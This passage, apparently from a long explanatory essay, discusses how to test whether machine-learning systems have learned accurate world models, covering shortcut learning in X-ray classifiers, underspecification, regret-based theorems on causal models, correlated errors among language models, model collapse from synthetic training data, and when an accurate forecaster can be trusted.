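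Other networks miss simple rules even when their data contain plenty of evidence for them. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds of 1,024 states with actions that followed a rule. In one world, "right" always undid "left", so if left led from state 2 to state 1, right led from 1 back to 2. They withheld 5 per cent of the moves, all of which a learner could have worked out from the rule and the remaining moves.

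The researchers trained networks in two ways on the same paths. When the networks were given every state along a path, they learned all the moves in their training data but did no better than guessing on the withheld ones. Larger networks and longer training didn't help. Many of the networks' mistakes came from treating two different actions as if they did the same thing. When the researchers hid the intermediate states, so that the networks had to work out the combined effect of several actions, accuracy on the withheld moves averaged 96 per cent. This held for three rules: that one action undoes another, that the order of two actions doesn't matter, and that two actions together equal a third.

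Even with this training, no network learned that repeating an action three, four or five times would lead back to the start. Networks trained on paths of two actions found 95 per cent of the moves that followed directly from the training data. They found only 49 per cent of those that depended on first inferring another withheld move, and 15 per cent of those that needed one more inference. Training on paths of four actions raised the 49 per cent figure to 95 per cent.

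Changing the training task can also help with the taxi problem. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network to predict several turns at once improved compression on the shortest-path data. This training also made the network slightly worse at telling different states apart, but a further change to the training offset this.

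### When a network fails the test

A tester who finds no sign of Newton's forces has ruled out one possible world model, but the network may have another. Liu and colleagues' Keplerian network would do worse than their Newtonian one on a test for forces, although it contains an accurate description of every orbit. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge in the orbit study that their method can only test for a world that someone has specified. Specifying the right world is not always enough either, because the taxi network failed a test for the right map even though Beckmann and colleagues found that map inside it.

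One approach is to test whether a network has learned a structure other than the true one. In the Othello experiments, Vafa and colleagues tested whether the networks grouped together boards with the same legal moves, and found that they treated such boards more alike than other pairs of boards. When they trained a network to reproduce the board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right. Distinguishing boards that allow the same moves does little to help a network predict legal moves.

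This doesn't prove that the network lacks a full board. In the taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, but they could still identify almost every intersection. The grouping also made the network more reliable, because when it confused two such intersections, its next turn was usually still legal.

Vafa and colleagues can also reply that their conclusion holds even if the network has some other kind of world model. A physicist who wants to get forces from a network trained to predict orbits needs to know whether it will supply them, and it doesn't. If it contains some other structure that predicts orbits, that structure won't give her the forces.

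The objection also becomes empty if its defenders never say which world they mean. Every network has internal states and a way of computing one from another, so anyone can call these a world model after the fact. To make a claim that could be false, they have to name the states and rules and show that the network uses them, as Beckmann and colleagues did when they moved the taxi.

Which test matters more depends on what the tester wants to know. An engineer repairing the taxi network needs to know that its map is sound and that the fault lies in tracking the taxi's position. A passenger gains nothing from a map that the network can't use, so the detour test is more useful to her. Some theorists have proved that an agent that performs well enough across a wide range of conditions must have a model of its world, but even an accurate model does not guarantee such performance.

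## Testing performance under changed conditions

A test on cases like those in the training data can't separate two models that give the same answers there, however differently they behave elsewhere. If $f$ and $g$ are the models and $P$ is the distribution that supplies the test cases, then

$$|\text{accuracy}_P(f) - \text{accuracy}_P(g)| \le P(f \ne g)$$

The right-hand side is the chance that the models disagree about a case drawn from $P$. If they disagree about one case in 10,000, a test of 1,000 cases has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such case. But those rare cases may be common where people later use the models. Researchers call it a distribution shift when the conditions of use differ from those of training or testing.

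Two models can also get the same score while making different mistakes. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of chest X-rays, and 90 per cent of the first hospital's patients have pneumonia, compared with 10 per cent of the second's. One model examines the lungs. Another looks only for the first hospital's label in the corner of the image and calls every patient with that label ill. Both are right 90 per cent of the time, but at a third hospital with a different label, the model that relies on the label would call everyone healthy. A shortcut is a rule like this one, which works on the training data for a reason that doesn't carry over to other data.

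### X-ray classifiers that relied on the hospital

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks and tested them on images from other hospitals. They measured the chance that a network scores a random infected patient higher than a random uninfected one, which would be 0.5 if the network were guessing. This chance fell from about 0.99 on images from the original sources to between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from the other hospitals.

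In one of the training sets DeGrave and colleagues used, the positive images came from one collection and the negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the diagnosis. They traced the networks' outputs partly to the letters that radiographers place on an image to mark left and right, and partly to how the patients were positioned. A second training set, with all its images from one region of Spain, did not solve the problem.

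Later work found that the benefit of removing a known shortcut may not carry over to new settings. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yuzhe Yang and colleagues trained networks not to use patients' demographic traits as shortcuts. These networks treated groups more equally on data like their training data, but often not on data from other hospitals.

### Fifty networks with the same score

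Sometimes a shortcut improves predictions on the training data. Doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion they suspect is cancerous, and one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink. The ink can carry information that the rest of the photograph lacks, so the most accurate network for those photographs would use it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes such cases from another kind of failure, in which a sound model and an unsound one predict equally well and the training procedure does not favor either. The paper calls such a procedure underspecified.

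Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects $\beta$ others a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, infections therefore grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$ a day, and epidemiologists can estimate only this difference from the case numbers. It is 0.1 both when $\beta$ is 0.6 and $D$ is 2 and when $\beta$ is 0.15 and $D$ is 20. In a city of a million people, the first epidemic peaks with about 15,000 people infected at once and the second with about 300,000. Case numbers from later in the epidemic would distinguish the two, but the city has to plan before then. Epidemiologists therefore estimate $D$ from studies of patients and $\beta$ from surveys of how many others each person meets a day.

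D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, on the same pictures, changing only the random starting point. On ordinary test pictures the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary pictures barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. A larger model with much more training data did better on both, at 86.2 and 55.5 per cent, but its copies also varied far more on distorted pictures than on ordinary ones.

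The fall in average accuracy shows that pixelated pictures are harder. The wider spread indicates underspecification, because it shows that the copies had learned different rules that scored about the same on the ordinary test. The same thing happened with ten networks that detected eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of them were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four camera types in their training data, but their calibration differed clearly on a fifth.

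Standard accuracy can help predict how a model will perform under new conditions. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues compared many models of widely differing accuracy and found that the more accurate ones usually also did better after a distribution shift. One exception was a set of tissue slides from different hospitals. These results are compatible with the earlier ones. A model that scores 86 per cent is probably a better choice for new conditions than one that scores 76, but the score is little help in choosing among fifty models that all score 76.

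### From low regret to a causal model

If good performance in one set of conditions shows so little, good performance in many sets of conditions might show more. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a theorem of this kind. They measure performance by regret, the average payoff an agent loses by not acting as well as possible:

$$\delta = E[U \mid \pi^*] - E[U \mid \pi]$$

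Here $U$ is the payoff, $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing, and $\pi^*$ is the best rule available to an agent that observes the same things. An intervention changes the conditions by setting or altering some quantity from outside. According to the theorem, if an agent has zero regret under every intervention and every random mixture of interventions, an observer can work out the causal graph and its probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

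The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent bets on whether a stranger will sleep well. A correct bet on good sleep pays £2, a correct bet on bad sleep pays £1, and a wrong bet pays nothing. Let $p$ be the chance of good sleep if everyone has to exercise. The observer tells the agent that, with probability $q$, the stranger will have to exercise and, otherwise, will have to exercise and then listen to loud music all night, which guarantees bad sleep. The chance of good sleep is then $qp$, so a bet on it is worth $2qp$ on average and the other bet is worth $1-qp$. The two are equal when

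$$q = \frac{1}{3p}$$

Of the two causal graphs that fitted the survey of exercise and sleep equally well, one had $p$ = 0.8 and the other had $p$ = 0.5. An agent with no regret starts to bet on good sleep when $q$ passes 0.42 in the first graph and 0.67 in the second. The observer raises $q$ until the bet changes and then solves for $p$. She repeats this for people who are not allowed to exercise, and if the value of $p$ she gets for them differs from the first, exercise affects sleep. Richens and Everitt's full proof starts with the quantities that directly determine the payoff and works back through their causes, holding everything else fixed at each step.

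An agent with some regret can switch too early or too late. If it may lose up to 5 pence a bet, the observer's estimate of $p$ in the first case could be anywhere from 76 to 84 per cent. If it may lose 25 pence, it could switch at 0.51 in either case, and the observer couldn't tell the graphs apart. In general, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and weak causal links are the first to disappear from the recovered graph. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find choices with low regret.

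Since the survey fits both graphs, no method that learns from it alone can guarantee low regret when someone makes everyone exercise.

The theorem's exceptions require a precise coincidence in the probabilities, as when a cause changes how much the payoff varies but not its average. More importantly, the theorem applies only if the agent's decision does not affect the quantities it is betting on, which is true of a diagnosis but not of a treatment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their surroundings.

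### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) change the agent's goals instead of its surroundings. Their world has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. An action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent receives a goal with several steps and tries to achieve it.

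To recover one of these probabilities, the observer offers a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens 30 per cent of the time. The observer asks it to do one of the following:

- press button A, then push the door 100 times and have it open at most $k$ times;
- press button B, then push the door 100 times and have it open more than $k$ times.

The robot's first move shows which outcome it is trying for. It should press B when $k$ is small and A when $k$ is large. The best possible robot switches at the median number of openings, 30. The observer subtracts one half from the switching point and divides by 100 to get an estimate of 29.5 per cent.

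A worse robot's switching point may be off, but not by much. The table shows how far off the estimate can be if the robot achieves each of these goals at least a given fraction as often as the best possible robot.

| Success compared with the best possible | Possible switching points | Estimated chance that the door opens (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30 | 29.5 |
| At least half | 28 to 32 | 27.5 to 31.5 |
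| At least a tenth | 24 to 36 | 23.5 to 35.5 |

Richens and colleagues prove a general limit on the error, which is looser than these exact figures:

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In this formula, $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ is the estimate. The regret $\delta$ is now a proportion, so 0.9 means the agent succeeds at least a tenth as often as the best possible agent. The goal's length, $n$, is its number of steps, which is 201 for 100 pushes. The limit is 4.6 percentage points for a perfect agent and 14.5 for one with a regret of 0.9. Making the goals ten times longer lowers the second agent's limit to 4.6 points. An agent can therefore fail most long tasks and still need accurate probabilities, provided it succeeds at least a tenth as often as the best possible agent on every goal in the test.

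Rare outcomes are an exception. If something happens once in 1,000 pushes, the best bet for 100 pushes is that it won't happen at all. The observer will estimate its probability as about zero, and the robot doesn't need a more accurate estimate to make that bet.

The theorem does not apply to agents with only immediate goals. Suppose two levers are equally likely to open a door. For a robot whose only goal is to open the door on the next step, pulling either lever is optimal, whether both work 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. Its choice can show at most that one lever is no worse than the other. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract any limit on the probabilities from such an agent, even a perfect one. With longer goals, the robot has to compare how likely different plans are to work, which requires more than a ranking of levers.

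They tried a simpler version of their procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Each agent had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals up to 50 steps long, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 15.7 percentage points for the least experienced agents to 3.4 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

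This test is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers built each agent with an explicit model of its world and a planner that used it. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent has one. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own models. After 10,000 steps they had tried each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a 20 per cent chance from 100 tries is off by about three percentage points on average.

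### Weaker assumptions

Two studies from 2026 relax these conditions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) allows an agent to choose at random and requires low regret only on average over the test goals. The argument starts from a single bet in which one side has a 70 per cent chance of winning and the other 30. Always choosing the worse side gives a proportional regret of 0.57, so an agent with a regret of 0.1 can choose it no more than 17.5 per cent of the time. Low regret shows much less when the bet is close. If the chances are 51 and 49 per cent, an agent could choose the worse side every time and have a regret of only 0.04.

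In the earlier theorem, long enough goals make the error as small as the observer likes. Under the weaker assumption, Nayebi's limit on the average error includes a term at least as large as the average regret, and longer goals do not reduce that term. This is expected, since an agent can do well on average while knowing nothing about a small part of its world.

Nayebi also considers agents that can't see the whole state. If two histories call for clearly different bets about the future, an agent with low regret must remember something that distinguishes those histories. An observer still may not be able to recover the hidden states, because different hidden worlds can produce the same observations.

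Even when the world is fully visible, an agent's choices can leave counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients. The agent's choices can reveal both cure rates, which are the effects of interventions, but not whether a patient cured by the first drug would also have recovered on the second. The same patients might respond to both drugs, or each drug might cure exactly the patients the other doesn't. Nayebi proves that, in general, even an observer who has recovered every transition probability exactly can't determine these counterfactuals.

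In the earlier theorems, the agent knows which conditions apply. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that must work this out from experience. For example, a robot might reach identical-looking junctions in two buildings, where the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other. If it does well in both, its memory at the junction must usually differ between them. Suppose it always reaches the junction, loses 10 points for a wrong turn, and has an average score within one point of the best possible in each building. If later rewards are not discounted, their theorem implies that an observer who could read the robot's memory could identify the building at least 90 per cent of the time.

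The memory does not have to distinguish between buildings where the same turns are right, and the theorem does not imply that the memory contains a map. Yamin and colleagues prove that an observer could decode from the memory what each action does, but only if the memory already predicts how well each action would serve a family of one-step test goals. That condition is so close to the conclusion that this second result does little to show which agents meet it.

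### What a tester would have to know

The theorems describe agents with low regret across a large set of conditions, and it is hard to show that a given agent is one of them. With ten yes-or-no quantities, an intervention can leave each one alone, reverse it, set it to yes or set it to no, which gives about a million combinations before counting mixtures of interventions. The proof needs fewer combinations, but checking each quantity against every setting of the other nine still takes more than 5,000.

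The number of goals needed for transition probabilities grows in a similar way. A world with 1,000 states and ten actions has 10 million combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 pushes for each combination and one goal for every value of $k$, the observer needs about a billion goals. She can cut this to about 70 million by halving the range of $k$ with each goal.

Asking an agent what it would do in these cases may be easy, but the answers are informative only if its regret is low. To measure regret, a tester has to know the best possible payoff. Someone who can calculate that payoff under every intervention probably already has the causal model, like the supervisor in Hössjer and colleagues' framework, who knew the true world. The theorems are therefore more useful for showing what a capable agent must have learned than for certifying that an agent is capable.

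Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model an observer recovers. An agent could be a table listing the right first move for every goal. The observer could recover the door's 30 per cent from the table, although the agent never calculates with that number. Whoever made the table needed the information, and a table for a large world would be impossibly long, so a capable agent of ordinary size probably uses a more compact method. This argument about storage is not part of the proof. To find out what an agent uses, a researcher has to change its internal state and watch what it does, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi network.

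### Better performance without better predictions

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether training an agent to predict its world is what makes it act better. They used a small language model that carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation. They trained one copy to predict what it would observe after each action, and rewarded it for close predictions. They trained a second copy the same way, except that the "correct" answer was a real observation from some other moment. A third copy received rewards at random.

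| Training | Predictions judged correct (per cent) | Successful attempts (per cent) | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 11 | 56 |
| True next observations | 57 | 37 | 84 |
| Mismatched observations | 27 | 35 | 83 |
| Random rewards | 53 | 30 | 87 |

When the model could choose from a list of possible actions, the copy with mismatched observations predicted much worse than the untrained model but succeeded three times as often. The copy with true observations had the highest success rate on a single attempt in this setting, by a small margin. When the model had to write the actions itself, the copy with true observations succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts, compared with 15 per cent for the copy with mismatched observations and 14 per cent for the copy with random rewards.

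Much of the improvement seems to have come from better habits. In the first version, the untrained model failed to carry out any action in 63 per cent of its steps and spent a quarter of them in loops. All three trained copies cut the failures to 20 per cent or less and the loops to about 3 per cent or less. They also compared alternative actions more often before choosing.

These results don't contradict the theorems, which apply when doing better depends on telling one possible world from another. These tasks weren't designed to require that. An agent can go from 11 to 35 per cent by no longer wasting its turns, which requires no knowledge of kitchens. The text experiments also used a single small model, and a stronger one that already acts sensibly might gain more from accurate predictions. But researchers should not attribute improved performance after this kind of training to a better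 world model without a control such as the mismatched observations.

### Repeats, variants and interventions

Testers who can't try every intervention can still learn more than they would from a single score. The easiest way is to ask the same question several times with small changes to the wording. A model might answer 97 per cent of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try, but only 86 per cent when it has to be right on all five versions of a question.

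The drop could come from random errors or from reliance on the wording. A model with an independent 3 per cent chance of error on each try would get five tries in a row right only 86 per cent of the time, even if it understood every question equally well. If a model instead always answers one wording correctly and another wrongly, that suggests it relies on the wording. The tester can distinguish the two by checking whether errors are scattered across the variants or recur on the same ones.

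An intervention can test whether a model relies on a suspected shortcut. Someone who thinks an X-ray classifier relies on the hospital's label can paste the other hospital's label over it and see whether the diagnosis changes. This test distinguishes the two programs in the invented example, even though they have the same accuracy. It works only for shortcuts someone has thought of. Images from a new hospital can expose shortcuts nobody suspected, but if accuracy falls, the tester still has to find out why.

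She can also train several copies of the model and compare their answers under the new conditions, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks, and pairs of them disagreed on 51 per cent of photographs showing everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. When two networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the average error rate had to be at least 25 per cent. The actual rate was 74 per cent, because pairs often gave the same wrong answer or two different wrong ones.

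If a model makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen variants, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the model fails on fewer than 1 per cent of variants chosen in the same way. If all 300 came from one type of scanner, the figure doesn't apply to other types.

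## Tracing whether a learner saw the world or another learner's output

To count a model's mistakes on those 300 variants, a tester needs the right answers. Laboratory tests on the patients show who has pneumonia, but a radiologist's reading of the same X-rays shows what she believes, and a model could match it perfectly by repeating her mistakes. The source of the data a model learns from matters for the same reason.

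Díaz-Pachón and colleagues distinguish three kinds of data with the example of a language model that classifies sentences as humorous or not. The true world is the reason why a sentence is or isn't funny. Primary data are sentences that people wrote, each labelled as humorous or not. Synthetic primary data are sentences that the model generated and labelled, which someone then uses to train another model. Secondary data are the model's explanations of why a sentence is or isn't funny. A person who collects these to form her own view is engaged in secondary learning, because she is learning the model's beliefs. The example is slightly awkward because the labels on the primary data are also opinions, though people's reactions are arguably the facts to be learned about humour.

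### What the next learner converges to

Suppose a colleague of the teacher who set the take-home test wants to know whether the pupil can add, but can only ask the teacher to guess. The teacher gives 47 per cent to ability, 47 per cent to help and 7 per cent to guessing, and each time she is asked she names one of them at random in those proportions. After thousands of answers, the colleague knows the three percentages almost exactly and knows no more about the pupil than the teacher does. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues state the general result as

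$$\tilde P_m \to P \qquad \text{and} \qquad P'_n \to P$$

Here $P$ is the original learner's belief, $\tilde P_m$ is the belief of someone with $m$ pieces of secondary data, and $P'_n$ is the belief of someone with $n$ pieces of synthetic primary data. As $m$ and $n$ grow without limit, both beliefs converge to $P$. They therefore settle on the true world only if the original learner already fully knew it.

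For synthetic data, the derivation assumes the feature-matching learner. An ordinary Bayesian can end up worse off. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.52, and someone who has seen seven heads in ten tosses believes it is about 0.67, give or take 0.13, so she still considers 0.52 plausible. She then writes a program that produces heads two thirds of the time and gives its output to a friend, who thinks the tosses are real. With enough of them, the friend becomes certain that the chance is 0.67 and rules out the true value, which she had not done.

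### Many observers instead of one

Language models learn mostly from text by many authors, a good number of whom saw what they describe. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues treat such a collection as a single learner whose belief is the average of the authors' beliefs, weighted by how much each wrote. Any learner that samples from the collection then converges to that average.

However, averaging beliefs is a poor way to use reports. Suppose 100 people each toss the same coin ten times, and each starts with belief spread evenly over all chances of heads. Each person's final belief has a standard deviation of about 0.13. The average of their beliefs is centred close to 0.52, but its standard deviation is about 0.19, wider than a typical member's. A learner who knows how they formed their beliefs can work out how many heads each person saw, combine the 1,000 tosses and reach a standard deviation of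 0.016 without tossing the coin herself.

The limit therefore depends on the group of observers being fixed and the learner only reproducing their average belief. Her belief converges to the true chance if new people keep tossing the coin independently and she pools their evidence, but not if the same 100 people keep repeating their reports.

A language model has no record of how each author reached a conclusion, but it can still benefit from learning from many authors. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that exactly reproduces an equal mixture of its sources can't do better on average than the best of them. A model that nearly always picks its most probable answer can do better than its best source, because this works like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chess games between weak players. The models trained on players rated up to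 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when set to choose this way. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers attribute to less variety in its data.

The most common answer can be right even when most sources are usually wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large set of facts and 100 simulated authors, each of whom knew a random fifth of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. If 20 authors give the right answer and the other 80 are spread across 40 wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only about two votes.

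The vote fails when non-experts share a misconception, but a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues' models could also combine facts that no single author had put together, though less reliably. They correctly answered 34 per cent of the questions that required this, compared with 20 per cent for a simple shortcut. When they wrote out the intermediate step, they answered more than 60 per cent correctly.

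*Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives a clearer case of a model that found something none of its sources stated. The researchers trained a language model on distances between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". When asked, the model could identify the place as Paris. Other models trained on single coin tosses could state whether the coin was biased. The method was unreliable for smaller models and more complicated facts, but where it worked, the model had used reports as evidence about the world.

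### When the sources share their mistakes

All of this depends on the sources making different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when the models came from different companies.

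Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models on 568 questions. If the models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces error variance only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters would. Averaging an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to averaging only 1.3 independent forecasters.

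These figures partly reflect the questions asked. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will agree more than chance predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, even if nothing connects them. Forecasters can also share an error without either making a mistake. If two of them rightly give an event a 10 per cent chance and it happens, both will be off by 0.9. The correlation of 0.77 therefore overstates how many faults the models share. Kim and colleagues avoid some of this by counting only questions that both models got wrong, but unconnected models can still choose the same wrong answer if it is a tempting one.

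### Training on generated data

According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026), developers now routinely train language models on synthetic data because they have used up the high-quality human text. The best-known warning about this practice is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), a study of chains of models in which each learns from the output of the one before.

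Rare events disappear first. An event with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000. If it doesn't appear, a model that matches the sample exactly gives it a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can recover it. Shumailov and colleagues call the whole process model collapse. For a normal distribution, they proved that the variance eventually shrinks to zero while the estimate drifts ever further from the truth. This is worse than Díaz-Pachón and colleagues' limit, which assumes unlimited data at each step, because with limited data every copy adds its own error.

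Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points when each new version trained only on the previous version's text. When they kept a random tenth of the original text at each step, performance fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that the error levels off if researchers add generated data to the original data instead of replacing the original.

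Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out exactly how much real data is enough in a simple case. Their learner estimates a normal distribution from a growing pile of data. Each round adds a batch that comes partly from the world and partly from the learner's current estimate, and the learner can't tell which items are which. The estimate converges to the truth if and only if

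$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

where $n_t$ is the number of items added in round $t$, $\alpha_t$ is the share of them that is generated, and $N_{t+1}$ is the size of the pile afterwards. Each term is the share of the pile that consists of fresh real data. Any fixed proportion of real data in the batches satisfies the condition, however small.

The coin example shows why a little real data is enough. If the current estimate is 0.70 and nine tenths of the new tosses are generated, the new tosses come up heads 68.2 per cent of the time on average. Because the generated tosses only repeat the old estimate, the real ones can pull the estimate towards 0.52.

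That pull can be extremely weak. If less than half of each batch is generated, the average squared error of the estimated mean shrinks at the same rate as with real data alone. When 90 per cent is generated, halving that error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99 per cent it takes about $10^{15}$ times as much. If no real data arrive after the start, the error never falls below its initial value and never rises above twice that value. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues are therefore right to be pessimistic about a learner that receives only generated data, but too pessimistic about one that also keeps receiving real data.

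*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, since it finds that collapse persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. One difference is the source of the synthetic data. Turgeman and Tirer's synthetic data improve as the learner does. If a tenth of the tosses instead always come from a coin with two heads, the learner converges to 0.568 however many tosses it sees. Researchers also define collapse differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as a model doing much worse than it would with the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a learner whose data are 90 per cent synthetic can collapse while converging to the truth.

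Results for normal distributions do not carry over to every model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs families of distributions in which a single round of generated data, equal in size to the real data, can ruin a good estimate. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on a mix of real and generated data. Its pictures improved whenever some of the data were real, but the improvement eventually stopped when most were generated.

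### Checkers that are learners and checkers that are not

Developers usually filter generated data before training on it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a checker that accepts or rejects each generated item based on its own belief about the truth. For linear regression, they proved that repeated training on the accepted items can lead the learner to the centre of that belief. A stricter checker speeds this up but doesn't change where the learner ends up. If the checker is slightly biased, the learner may improve for several rounds and then get worse.

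They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on the tenth of its own output that a checker rated most realistic. It scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. But the checker had learned from those 60,000 images, so the generator was learning from them indirectly. Checkers trained on fewer real images helped less, and image quality declined with the weakest.

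A language model that grades other models has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as right if they would have given the same one.

A proof checker, a running program or a laboratory test can supply primary data, because its result depends on what is being tested and not on what anyone believes about it. Primary data $D$ have probability $P(D \mid x_0)$, where $x_0$ is the true world. For synthetic data, the probability is the average of $P(D \mid x)$ over the worlds that some learner believes in.

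Suppose an AI system writes a proof that certain equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, and a proof checker accepts it. A mathematician complains that the system took the method from her unpublished work. Whether she is right affects who gets credit, but not whether the theorem is true, because a sound checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

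The primary data cover only what the checker examined. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask, and the theorem is about equations, not about water, which is made of molecules and can't reach infinite speed. A rejected proof shows little about the theorem, which may be true even if the proof is faulty. Running a program shows only what it does with the inputs someone tried. Independent repeats can average out the noise in a laboratory measurement, but if every repeat uses the same contaminated sample, the experimenter is in the same position as Roxanne with her fuel gauge.

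### What to ask about a system's sources

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a mountain road is open should find out who last saw the road. If the chatbot cites ten websites, she should also check whether they got the news independently. Suppose she starts with even odds that the road is open, and each site is right 80 per cent of the time. If ten independent sites all report that it is open, the odds rise to about a million to one. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds are four to one. Asking a second chatbot adds little if it used the same websites.

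If the system reports that it checked its answer, she should find out what did the checking and whether the check could have shown the answer to be wrong. Another model's approval is only more model output, and that model may miss the same errors. A photograph taken this morning is an observation, provided it really came from the road's camera.

A company that buys a model for repeated use should ask its developer how much of the training data other models generated, whether fresh observations are still coming in, and what data the filters were trained on. It should also ask who supplied the answers for the accuracy test. If another model wrote them, a score of 95 per cent means that the two models agreed on 95 per cent of the questions.

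## Deciding what an accurate system can be trusted to do

Suppose the company finds that the test answers came from people who saw the facts, and that the model matched 95 per cent of them. Whether that is good enough depends on how the company will use the model.

### Forecasting when conditions stay the same

A council that decides each morning whether to close a riverside road mainly needs good forecasts. Closing the road doesn't affect the river, and past floods are a fair guide to future ones as long as the river and the weather behave much as they used to.

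The statistician Leo Breiman thought his profession undervalued this kind of success. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes two cultures among statisticians. Those in the first assume a model of how nature produces the data and estimate its parameters. Those in the second treat that process as unknown and look for the algorithm that best predicts held-out data. Breiman counted himself in the second culture, and he put 98 per cent of statisticians in the first.

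As a consultant, he had helped the US Environmental Protection Agency to detect chlorine in compounds from the recorded weights of their fragments. He used what chemists knew to write 1,500 yes-or-no questions, and an algorithm arranged them into a decision tree. The tree was right 95 per cent of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. The agency could rely on that figure for similar compounds without a theory of how molecules break up.

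David Cox, another statistician, disagreed with the main thrust of Breiman's article in a comment published alongside it. But he accepted, somewhat against his instincts, that a purely empirical method is sometimes better, and gave real-time flood forecasting as a probable example. The user of such a method has to monitor whether the predictor remains stable and recalibrate it from time to time.

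The council also needs the right measure of accuracy. If the road floods on 5 per cent of days, someone who never predicts a flood is right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose that closing the road costs £10,000, and leaving it open during a flood costs £200,000. The council should close it whenever the chance of a flood is above

$$\frac{10{,}000}{200{,}000} = 5 \text{ per cent}$$

It therefore needs forecasts that are well calibrated around 5 per cent and that separate the riskier days from the safer ones. Breiman applied a similar standard to his own attempt to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables. He called it a failure because the final predictor gave too many false alarms.

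### When the decision changes the outcome

A hospital that decides whom to admit is in a different position, because admission affects the patient's chance of survival. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one set of patients, a network gave a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

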